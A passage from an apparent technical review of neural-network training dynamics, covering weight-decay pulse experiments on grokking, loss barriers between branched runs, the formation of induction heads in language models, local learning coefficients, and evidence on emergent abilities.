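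When the solution becomes fixed depends on the size of the disturbance. Late in training it also depends on the direction, because the networks tolerated random changes better than equally large steps along the gradient of a random batch. Branching points found with batch noise may therefore not apply to other disturbances, such as a change in weight decay.

*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a transition from a chaotic phase of training to a stable one. In the stable phase, learning is more constrained, but the network still learns better than a linear approximation of it would.

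### Weight-decay pulses on the plateau

Lin and Wang applied the branching test to grokking in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. They branched each run at many points on the plateau and changed only the weight decay, for 500 epochs. They then restored the original weight decay and trained each branch until it generalized or reached epoch 40,000.

The experiments used three tasks. In parity matching, the network determines whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. In sparse parity, it receives 50 bits and must determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd, with no indication of which three matter. The third task is addition modulo 67.

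| | Parity matching | Sparse parity | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 304 (267 distinct) | 550 | 570 |
| Baseline weight decay | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Baseline runs | 30 | 24 | 16 |
| Pulse starts | 8,119 | 8,975 | 6,832 |
| Branches | 81,190 | 89,750 | 68,320 |

Lin and Wang ran 239,260 branches from 70 baseline runs. They started weight-decay pulses every 25 epochs, from the first checkpoint with perfect training accuracy until 1,000 epochs before the baseline run reached 95% test accuracy. At each starting point, they tried ten pulses, which raised or lowered the weight decay by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25.

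Every step used the whole training set, and each branch resumed from the complete saved state, including the optimizer's running averages. The pulse is therefore the only difference between a branch and its baseline, which makes the design closer to that of Kwok and colleagues than to the original branching test.

The pulses were fairly gentle. With a learning rate of 0.001, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction 0.001·λ per step, where λ is the weight decay. If the loss gradient did nothing to restore the weights, the strongest increase in λ would leave them about 12% smaller after 500 steps than they would otherwise be, and the weakest about 2.5% smaller.

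### Ordered timing and falling barriers

One parity-matching run fitted its training set at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at epoch 9,625. Weight-decay pulses that started before about epoch 5,000 changed the time of generalization, but the change had no stable relation to the pulse's size or direction. The effects became consistent around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance. From then on, more weight decay brought generalization forward, less delayed it, and stronger pulses had larger effects.

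To measure this across runs, Lin and Wang fitted a straight line to the timing shifts from the five pulse sizes in each direction. Even if the five shifts are shuffled at random among the sizes, R² (the share of variation that the line explains) averages ¼. They therefore rescaled it as

(R² − ¼) / (1 − ¼),

which is 0 on average for shuffled responses and 1 for a perfectly linear one. Averaged over the 30 parity-matching runs, this score rose during the plateau and approached 1 near its end.

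Other measurements gave little sign of the change. The weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at training fit for most of the plateau, and its small movements did not track the new ordering. In four runs, Lin and Wang also adapted the restricted loss that Nanda and colleagues had used to follow the Fourier circuit, keeping only the part of the output that matches the parity rule. This loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss, whereas the timing effects were in order roughly 4,000 epochs before the baseline reached 90% test accuracy.

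The connectivity test measured the test-loss barrier at 51 points on the line between each branch and the baseline run, using the weights from when each run first reached 95% test accuracy. The barrier fell toward zero for later pulses. In parity matching, it dropped steeply around when the timing effects became ordered, and stronger pulses left larger barriers. Late pulses that left almost no barrier still shifted the time of generalization in the expected order.

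Lin and Wang call this combination canalization, a term the biologist Conrad Waddington used for development that becomes harder to divert. Early pulses can change which solution the run reaches, while late ones mostly change how soon it gets there.

They connect the late plateau to the slow drift that Boursier and colleagues describe. Its speed is proportional to the weight decay, so the distance covered depends only on the total weight decay applied over time. A pulse of size Δλ that lasts τ epochs should then shift generalization by

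ΔT = −τ·Δλ/λ₀,

where λ₀ is the baseline weight decay. For the strongest increase, that is 25 epochs earlier in parity matching, 63 in modular addition and 83 in sparse parity, wherever on the plateau the pulse falls. Comparing the measured shifts with these figures would test the drift account more strictly than their order does, because many other accounts also predict that stronger regularization speeds up generalization.

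Parity matching fits the theory only loosely. The theory assumes very weak weight decay and a falling norm, but in these runs the norm barely changed for most of the plateau. Lin and Wang explain this as a balance in which updates from the loss roughly replace what weight decay removes. The replacement has to be fast, since weight decay of 5.0 alone would shrink the weights to about 37% of their size every 200 epochs, and a plateau of 5,000 epochs contains 25 such periods.

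### Modular addition and ℓ1 regularization

In modular addition, the barriers were already low well before the timing effects became ordered. For part of the plateau, pulses could no longer send the run to a solution separated from the baseline's by a barrier, but they still had irregular effects on the run's timing. Low barriers and ordered timing therefore develop separately, even though they appear at nearly the same time in parity matching.

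The competition between frequencies that He and colleagues found within each hidden unit may explain this. A frequency's growth depends on cos(2φ − ψ), where φ and ψ are its phases in the unit's input and output weights. The frequency with the best combination of large initial amplitude and well-aligned phases outgrows the others and dominates the unit. If the same happens in Lin and Wang's networks, the initial weights have largely determined each unit's frequency by the time of the first pulse, and later pulses mainly affect how fast the other frequencies fade. Lin and Wang did not test this, and the proof by He and colleagues assumes small initial weights.

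Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, showed that regularization toward sparse or low-rank weights, as well as weight decay, can produce grokking when a network with that property generalizes. Lin and Wang repeated their test in one of these settings, addition modulo 97 with 40% of the table for training. Instead of weight decay, it used an ℓ1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushed many weights toward zero. The pulses raised or lowered this penalty by 15% to 75% for 500 updates.

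The direction of the effect became consistent before generalization was visible, with a stronger penalty speeding up generalization and a weaker one delaying it. The effects became ordered by pulse size later, closer to generalization. The test-loss barrier stayed close to zero for most of the scan, so it cannot show when the solution became fixed. The training-loss barrier, however, collapsed late in the plateau.

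The difference may arise because networks with 95% test accuracy still make test errors, and averaging two of them may cancel some of these errors and hide a barrier in test loss. Their training loss is already low, so any rise along the line between them stands out. Lin and Wang report only test-loss barriers for the weight-decay experiments, so the late collapse under ℓ1 regularization and the collapse under weight decay were measured in different losses. A training-loss barrier may have lasted longer in the weight-decay runs than the test-loss results indicate.

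### Which runs entered the analysis

Clean grokking was rare in parity matching. Lin and Wang screened 1,000 runs, and 177 finished with at least 95% test accuracy. They required a gap of at least 5,000 epochs between 99% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy, and a rise from 55% to 75% test accuracy in under 1,000 epochs. Only 105 runs met all the conditions, and the main analysis used the first 30. For sparse parity, they also excluded runs whose test accuracy dropped during the rise, which left 24 of 508 runs.

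This selection makes sense because the experiment needs a long plateau and one clear time of generalization, but it limits the parity results to runs that stayed on the plateau unusually long and then changed quickly. In a run that generalizes in several stages, the barriers might also fall in stages, or fall before the plateau begins. The 16 modular addition runs are a useful check because they were not screened, and they showed consistent timing effects and falling barriers. However, all runs within a task shared one training set, so the repeated runs test the effect of different initial weights but not different data.

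Some branches, especially in parity matching, also had not reached 95% test accuracy by epoch 40,000, so they have no endpoint for measuring a barrier. If the pulse had diverted these branches most, leaving them out understates the barriers. Where such failures are concentrated among early pulses, the true fall in the barrier would be larger than reported.

### Less time to diverge

A branch that starts late has less time to move away from the baseline before both generalize. Barriers might fall because of this shorter time apart rather than because the solution is more firmly fixed.

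Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, give a reason to take this objection seriously. When both endpoints are minima with similar curvature, they approximate the barrier at the midpoint as

B ≈ ⅛·dᵀHd,

where d is the difference between the two sets of weights and H is the matrix of curvatures. Halving the distance would make the barrier four times lower. The approximation came reasonably close to the measured barriers for ResNet-20 classifiers. It is only a rough guide for grokking runs at 95% test accuracy, because their test loss is still falling and they are not at a minimum of it.

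Even so, the time left for the runs to diverge shrinks too gradually to explain a steep drop in the barrier in the middle of the plateau. In the parity-matching run above, the baseline generalizes 4,625 epochs after a pulse at epoch 5,000 and 4,125 epochs after one at epoch 5,500. If distance grew in proportion to time, the barrier would be only about 20% lower for the later pulse. Very fast exponential divergence could produce a larger drop, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither distance nor barriers grew exponentially in their image classifiers.

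Lin and Wang reply with their own comparison, from three parity-matching runs. They took pulses from the point where the timing effects first became ordered and from 500 epochs earlier. They followed both sets for several thousand epochs and plotted the direction of each weight update in two dimensions. The branches from the earlier pulses clearly departed from the baseline, while those from the later pulses largely overlapped with it.

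This supports their interpretation, because the two sets had similar amounts of time to diverge. But the plots show update directions, not barriers, and two networks can move in parallel while staying far apart. Lin and Wang do not report the distances between their endpoints, so some late barriers may be low only because the two networks are almost the same.

Studies outside grokking have controlled more directly for how long the copies train after branching. Frankle and colleagues repeated their test on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 but trained every pair of copies for as many steps after branching as a full run takes. The results were almost unchanged. In the undated manuscript *Linear Mode Connectivity in Branching SGD Trajectories*, Shapira varied the lengths of shared and separate training independently. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, once the shared training was long enough, the barrier stayed low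 however long the copies trained apart, although their weights and predictions continued to diverge. One pair branched at about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and was still linearly connected at about 70%.

Singh and colleagues also tracked the error between ResNet-20 siblings as they trained. For copies that branched in the first few epochs, a barrier of high error appeared within 10 to 20 further epochs and lasted until the end of training. If grokking runs behave similarly, thousands of epochs would be more than enough time for a barrier to appear.

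In one language-model experiment, siblings grew far apart with only a small barrier between them. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights and replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch, at step 200 of 9,536. They compared each finished model with a twin trained on the original row, so the two had almost all of training to separate. The distance between twins was 44.1% of the distance between models with different random seeds, but the barrier was only 3.0% as high. The 44.1% probably understates how far apart the twins were, because different seeds also place similar units in different positions, which inflates the distance between those models.

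The objection is therefore weak for the drop in the middle of the plateau. It is stronger for the last pulses, which ended only 500 epochs before the baseline reached 95% test accuracy. A cleaner test would compare each branch with its baseline a fixed number of epochs after the pulse and measure the barrier in training loss. Both networks fit the training data at that point, so neither would need to have generalized.

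### A fixed solution and a crossed barrier

Lin and Wang measured when a run's eventual solution becomes hard to change. Every line they tested connected two networks that had already generalized, so the barriers along those lines do not show whether a barrier separates a memorizing network from a generalizing one.

The four-weight network from the earlier sections can make the distinction concrete if it has a second unit that reads the general rule:

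f = a₁·b₁·x₁ + a₂·b₂·x₂ + a₃·b₃·x₂.

As before, x₁ is the memorized lookup and x₂ the rule. Suppose one sibling generalizes through unit 2 and another through unit 3. Each can move from the pure lookup along a quarter circle of zero training loss without crossing a barrier, but the straight line between the finished siblings has a barrier of 0.25 in both training and test loss. If both generalize through unit 2 instead, there is no barrier between them, but the straight line from the lookup to either one still has a training-loss barrier of 0.25.

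Low barriers between late branches are just as consistent with a real escape from memorization. If the only way out led over one low pass in the loss landscape, late branches would all cross there and end up connected. High barriers between early branches don't show that the networks use different mechanisms, because the siblings in the example differ only in which unit applies the rule. Lin and Wang did not try reordering units. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units in their image classifiers without reducing the barriers, though they could not rule out that a better ordering would reduce them.

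In ordinary image classifiers, sibling runs can become linearly connected before the barrier between the current and final weights disappears. VGG-16 siblings were linearly connected if they branched after iteration 1,000, but Frankle's separate study found barriers on the line to the final weights until iteration 8,000. For ResNet-50, the corresponding points were about iteration 22,500 (epoch 18) and iteration 50,000. The comparison is approximate because one study measured error and the other loss. It suggests that training noise could no longer change the region where these networks would finish, even while a barrier still lay on the straight line from the current weights to that region.

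Lin and Wang's saved checkpoints allow the same comparison for grokking. They include the full state of the network at every pulse start and the baseline network at 95% test accuracy. Measuring training loss on the straight line between the two would give a before-and-after barrier for each of the 23,926 pulse starts, to plot against the barrier between siblings. If the before-and-after barrier outlasted the sibling barrier, the solution would have become fixed before the network was linearly connected to it.

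## Induction-head formation in small language models

Induction heads appear while a language model is still far from fitting its training text, and the training loss falls as they form, whereas a grokking network has already fitted its training set when it generalizes. Researchers know the induction circuit in detail and have followed its formation in dozens of models. But no published study appears to have measured the loss along a path between checkpoints from before and after the circuit forms, so any evidence for or against a loss barrier is indirect.

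### The two-head circuit

Suppose a text begins "Mrs Dalloway met Mrs", with each word as one token. Two attention heads in different layers can together predict "Dalloway":

1. At position 2, a previous-token head attends to position 1 and copies into position 2 the information that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. At position 4, the induction head in a later layer compares the current token, "Mrs", with the copied information at every earlier position. Position 2 matches.
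3. The induction head attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which raises the probability of "Dalloway".

The match depends on the token before position 2, and only the first head supplies that information, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form the circuit. The circuit doesn't store particular pairs of words, so it also works on random tokens that never occurred together in training.

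*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token it should copy, and its output must raise that token's probability. This definition also works for large models whose weights nobody has analysed.

### The change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, each of which removed one attention head to measure the effect. They measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th.

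In models with more than one layer, the gain rose abruptly from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed at that level for the rest of training. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the correct 500th token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability of the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss fell more steeply for a while, leaving a bump in the loss curve. One-layer models had no bump and no induction heads.

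To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one head could do the work of two. In attention, each position j has a key, a vector that later positions compare with their own queries. The "smeared key" design replaces the key kⱼ with

σ(α)·kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))·kⱼ₋₁,

where σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. Each key can now include information about the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models did develop the gain, and deeper models developed it earlier than before.

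The ablations are stronger evidence than the timing. In small attention-only models, they showed that almost all of the gain in in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and only about 15 checkpoints of each, so the evidence there is only that induction heads formed at about the same time as in-context learning improved. Both changes could have a common cause, such as the model's layers starting to build on each other's output.

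The transition made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the model got much better at completing "The Dursleys", which had already appeared in the text. It got worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Three parts that grow together

An abrupt change could mean the network crossed a barrier, but it could also come from several parts that grow smoothly and are useful only in combination. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested the second possibility in two-layer attention-only transformers. The task used images rather than text. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then a character from one of the same two classes, and the network had to give that last character's label. The labels changed at random from sequence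 to sequence, so the network had to read them from the context.

The loss first stalled while the network picked randomly between the two labels, with 50% accuracy, then dropped suddenly as accuracy rose to 99.99%. To find the cause, Singh and colleagues used a method called clamping. From the first training step, they held chosen activations at the values a working part of the circuit would produce and let the network learn the rest. They did this with a single induction head in the second layer.

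| Parts supplied by clamping | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
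| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to an exponential fall |

The abrupt drop disappeared when only one part was left to learn. The parts also responded to different features of the data. More character classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy model that learns the product of three vectors. A version with single numbers a, b and c has the loss

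L = ½(1 − abc)².

Under gradient descent with very small steps, a grows at the rate bc(1 − abc), which is tiny while b and c are tiny. The timings below assume that every learned number starts at 0.01 and the others are fixed at 1.

| Numbers to learn | Time until abc = 0.1 | Further time until abc = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 98 | 2.0 |
| a and b | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| a | 0.1 | 2.2 |

All three numbers grow throughout the long plateau, but their product is too small to affect the loss. The plateau lies near a saddle point, where the slope is almost zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The loss falls all the way along the straight line from the start to (1, 1, 1). An abrupt change can therefore happen without a loss barrier between the networks before and after it.

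The toy model has no useful mechanisms at the start of training, but a language model already predicts common phrases when its induction heads form. Building the circuit in a language model might therefore disturb an existing mechanism, and the clamping experiments could not show this.

### When the heads form in open models

A before-and-after test needs checkpoints from the right moment. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the moment depends on how much text the model processes per step. They fitted the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to emerge as

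N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38,

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in a sequence. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is therefore specific to the training recipes behind it.

The Pythia models, an open family with many public checkpoints, train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 2.1 million tokens. For this batch size and sequence length, the formula puts the onset of induction-head formation at about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only public family with early enough checkpoints to study this process.

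In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked individual heads in three open models and scored each by its selectivity, which is its attention to the token that induction would copy, divided by a baseline for other positions. In Pythia 1B, the head that was the strongest induction head at the end of training had a selectivity of 4 after 1.1 billion tokens (step 512) and 172 after 6.3 billion (step 3,000). A separate check found a head with a selectivity of 125 at step 1,000. OLMo 1B had three heads above 50 by 23 billion tokens. OLMoE already had at least five at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so it has no public checkpoint from before the transition.

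Xu also measured the effective number of dimensions in which a head's output varied. For the same Pythia head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the head's selectivity was still below 1. The head's output was changing well before it attended to the right token, which fits a gradual build-up.

The heads that first carry out induction are often not the ones that do so at the end of training. Xu found that the overlap between the two sets (the number of heads in both divided by the number in either) was about 0.3 in all three models. In OLMoE, the selectivity scores of the two most selective early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. In OLMo, the early heads continued to carry out induction and other heads began to do so too. This turnover could itself create a loss barrier on the straight line between checkpoints, so a checkpoint taken soon after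 the transition is a better endpoint than the final model.

### The volume of weights around a solution

Researchers who track attention heads have to know which circuit they are looking for. The local learning coefficient (LLC) requires no such knowledge, because it describes the shape of the loss around a network. Let w* be a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks toward zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to

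ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the LLC. Equivalently, halving a very small ε multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ).

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so the LLC, λ, is 1. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, and halving ε divides its area by √2, so λ = ½. Each direction in which the loss grows quadratically thus adds ½ to the LLC, a direction in which it grows as w⁴ adds ¼, and an unused weight adds nothing.

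The losses w² and 100w² have the same local learning coefficient (LLC), although the second has 100 times the curvature. The LLC therefore does not measure curvature, so it measures something different from the curvature barriers that Di Carlo and colleagues found along low-loss paths.

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They start at the checkpoint and take many small steps. Each step combines a push toward lower loss on a batch of text, a pull back toward the checkpoint and some random noise. The estimate is

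λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint),

where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the samples can spread out without raising it much, and the estimate is low. The formula gives the right answer in the simplest case: for a quadratic loss in d directions, and with a negligible pull toward the checkpoint, the average rise is d/(2nβ), so λ̂ = d/2.

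The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined at a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, the samples can move to a lower-loss solution and give a negative estimate. The true LLC of a transformer is also unknown. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

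### Five stages of a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. At each checkpoint they ran 20 sampling chains of 200 steps. They smoothed the LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, which divided the run into five stages. They then looked for matching changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads.

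| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What the model acquired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams (which token tends to follow which) |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams (longer phrases) and use of token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and the gain from earlier text |
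| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The first four stages recurred in all five runs with different random seeds, but the stage boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the cutoff for counting a stretch as level.

The induction circuit forms over two stages, starting with the previous-token heads. Earlier, during LM2, the heads that would later make up the circuit had already begun to write to and read from the same parts of the model's internal representation, before any measurable change in their attention patterns or in the model's outputs. Like Xu's measurements, this suggests that the circuit builds up gradually.

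The fall in the LLC during LM3 is harder to explain. It suggests that the network became simpler while its loss improved. Hoogland and colleagues propose that interactions between heads may be involved. Wang and colleagues tested whether coordination between heads displaces some of the simpler phrase statistics the heads had stored. If it displaces many of them, the straight line between checkpoints could pass through networks that have lost some of the old statistics but cannot yet use the new circuit.

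The theory behind the LLC also allows sudden changes, but in a different process from training. In Bayesian learning, every setting of the weights has a probability, and the probability of a region depends on roughly

n·(loss) + λ·ln n,

where a lower value is better. As n grows, the first term matters more, so a region with lower loss and a higher LLC can suddenly take over. This comparison doesn't involve a path between the two regions. Gradient descent has to travel from one network to the next, so a change in the LLC cannot show whether a barrier lay in the way.

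Wang and colleagues also estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) for individual heads on specific kinds of text. On ordinary training text, the two induction heads ended with nearly identical values. On computer code, one had a clearly higher value, and removing that head did the most damage in passages with punctuation and special characters. Measurements on a specialized dataset can reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the average over all text, and the same may be true of loss barriers.

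### The missing interpolation test

A search of preprints found no study that interpolated between checkpoints from before and after induction heads form. The search also covered mode connectivity of pretraining checkpoints, interpolation across a phase transition in a language model, and the connectivity of early Pythia checkpoints. It did not cover blogs or forums, where an informal version of this experiment may exist.

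Other tests on transformers compare different pairs of models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) measures loss barriers between independently trained models. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) interpolates between a trained transformer and one whose weights were set by hand to learn from context, so both endpoints can already do this.

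The closest result comes from research on averaging checkpoints. In *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training*, Sanyal, Neerkaje and colleagues (2023) drew a straight line between Pythia 1B checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 20,000, or about 4 and 42 billion tokens. They measured perplexity on books at six points, including the two ends, and found a barrier. They found none on two lines between later checkpoints. Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, if perplexity rises above the line joining its endpoint values, loss does too.

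This pair probably doesn't span the transition. Xu found a strong induction head in Pythia 1B at step 1,000, although more heads may have joined between steps 2,000 and 3,000. The step numbers may not carry over exactly, because Sanyal and colleagues used models trained on a deduplicated version of the text. If the main circuit was in place by step 2,000, something else caused most of the barrier. The network was still changing fast then, and the endpoints were 18,000 steps apart. Frankle found similar barriers on lines from early checkpoints of ordinary image classifiers. A barrier across induction-head formation would therefore mean little without comparison pairs.

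### Choosing the loss and the comparison pairs

Olsson and colleagues describe the bump as a period when loss falls faster, not a rise in loss, so the training run already provides a curved low-loss path between the weights before and after the bump. It is an open question whether loss also stays low along the straight line between them.

Because the loss falls across the transition, the size of the barrier depends on the baseline. In the three-number model, the loss at a fraction s of the way along the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) is ½(1 − s³)². It starts at 0.5 and is still 0.38 at the midpoint. The barrier is 0.25 relative to the average of the endpoint losses, about 0.14 relative to a straight line between them, and zero relative to the higher one. Only a rise above the earlier checkpoint's loss would be evidence against this kind of gradual build-up.

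The average loss on ordinary text could also hide a barrier. If 2% of tokens depend on the circuit and their loss rises by 1 nat in the middle of the line, the average rises by only 0.02 nats. In the model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the loss fell by 0.58 nats over LM3 and LM4, which could easily mask such a rise. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) similarly notes that a smooth improvement in the overall loss of masked language models, which fill in missing words, can conceal an abrupt gain in one ability. The opposite changes on "Dursleys" and "Mrs Potter" could also partly cancel in an average.

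A test should measure loss separately on ordinary text, repeated phrases in ordinary text, and repeated random tokens. On random tokens, the difference in loss between the first and second copies isolates the benefit of repetition, and so shows where the induction circuit starts to work along the line between the earlier and later networks. Repeated phrases are better for detecting a barrier, because the earlier network can already predict some of them from common n-grams, and interpolation could disrupt those predictions.

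The timing experiments also suggest useful controls. A one-layer model trained on the same text never forms the circuit, so the barriers between its checkpoints at the same steps would show how much of the barrier comes from ordinary early training. Smeared keys make the circuit form earlier in deeper models, and changing the batch size or sequence length shifts when it forms by a predictable amount. If the transition causes the barrier, the barrier should shift with it. The endpoints should also be equally far apart in weight space in every comparison.

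### Results that would fit a build-up or a switch

If the circuit builds up gradually, the loss on repeated phrases would not rise above its value at the earlier checkpoint. A line that crosses the transition would look much like a line of the same length that starts just after it, except that the loss would fall further. The benefit of repetition should appear only late on a line that starts from a checkpoint in LM1, because every part of the circuit is weak at first, and sooner on one that starts at the end of LM3, when the previous-token heads are largely in place.

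If the mechanism switches and the new circuit displaces the old one, the loss on repeated phrases would rise above the earlier checkpoint's before falling along the straight line between the two checkpoints. The networks partway along the line would have lost some n-gram predictions without gaining a working circuit. The rise should occur only for pairs of checkpoints that span the transition, move when the transition moves, and be absent from the one-layer model. Even then, it would show only that interpolating between the two sets of weights works badly, since training can go around a barrier on the straight line.

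The circuit measurements and clamping experiments make the gradual result more likely, at least for the model's improvement on repeated text. They provide less evidence about what happens to the older n-gram predictions, so a small barrier on the tokens those predictions cover would be less surprising than one on the whole text.

Sibling runs could also show whether models whose induction heads form earlier end up with similar solutions or only reach them sooner, which Aoyama and colleagues leave open. Researchers could branch one run before, during and after the transition, then compare the finished siblings. They would also need to check which heads carry out induction in each sibling. Singh and colleagues found that the strongest induction head in their network reached about 98% accuracy alone, and that the others together did about as well without it. Siblings could therefore use different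 heads for the same algorithm, and that difference alone could cause a barrier between them.

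## Emergent abilities in language-model pretraining

Induction heads are unusually well understood. For most skills that benchmarks test, such as arithmetic or answering science questions, nobody knows which circuit to look for, and researchers disagree about how often these skills appear abruptly.

### Smooth progress and sharp scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It collects benchmark tasks on which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in reply that most such jumps come from scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. It rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens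 and found that performance improved smoothly with model size.

Multiplication alone can produce the effect. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability p. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Probability per token (p) | Exact-match score | Loss per answer token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.51 |
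| 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

The exact-match score rises by less than 3 percentage points as p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, and by 89 points as p goes from 0.8 to 1.0.

The dispute was mainly about models of different sizes, but the arithmetic also applies to checkpoints from one run. A sharp rise in the score is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt change in the network. An abrupt change is still possible, because p is an average over many questions and can rise smoothly even if the model learns to answer each one suddenly, at a different time. An abrupt change in the network's internal workings, or in a graded measure such as the loss on the answers, would be better evidence.

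All-or-nothing scoring can also create an apparent barrier. Suppose p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.95 along the straight line between two checkpoints. At the midpoint, p is 0.725 and the exact-match score is 4%, while the average of the two endpoint scores is 30%. The score is 26 points below the moving baseline, even though the network improves all the way along the line. The loss on the answer tokens has no such barrier, since it is 0.32 at the midpoint, below the endpoint average of 0.37.

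Average next-token loss on ordinary text can hide a barrier that affects only a few tokens, as it can with induction heads. A path test for an ability therefore needs to measure loss on answers to tasks that require the ability, as well as loss on ordinary text.

### Syntactic attention in BERT-style models

BERT-style models, which learn to fill in masked words, show an abrupt change in training that corresponds to a known internal change. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues tracked how often individual attention heads' strongest attention matched the links in a grammatical analysis of the sentence, such as the link between a verb and its object.

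This syntactic attention appeared during a short window of pretraining in which the loss dropped steeply. Afterwards the models improved on grammar tests that pair an acceptable sentence with a slightly altered, unacceptable one. Counting only the strongest attention link imposes a threshold that could exaggerate how abruptly the heads changed, but the drop in loss doesn't depend on it.

Chen and colleagues also penalized attention between grammatically related words during training. Syntactic attention then did not form, and the models' grammatical abilities were weaker. Suppressing it only briefly, early in training, produced a better model than ordinary training did. They conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for these abilities but competes with other useful strategies.

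This competition is a reason to look for a loss barrier, because a network interpolated halfway between the checkpoints before and after the change might have lost part of the older strategy without yet having usable syntactic attention. The experiments did not include that interpolation, so they show an internal change but not whether a loss barrier accompanies it.

### Delayed benchmark gains in OLMoE

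*Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026) looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, a 7-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The study used ten evenly spaced checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 1.1 million. OLMoE already had induction heads at the first checkpoint, so the study does not cover their formation.

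The researchers counted a training passage as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. "Memorized" is used loosely, because OLMoE trains on most of its text only once and can reach a low loss on a passage before training on it. To test generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and gave it benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

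They then grouped the questions by the checkpoint from which OLMoE answered them consistently correctly, and matched each group to training passages on similar subjects. Mathematics gave these delays:

| Passages memorized at step | Matching questions reliably correct from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
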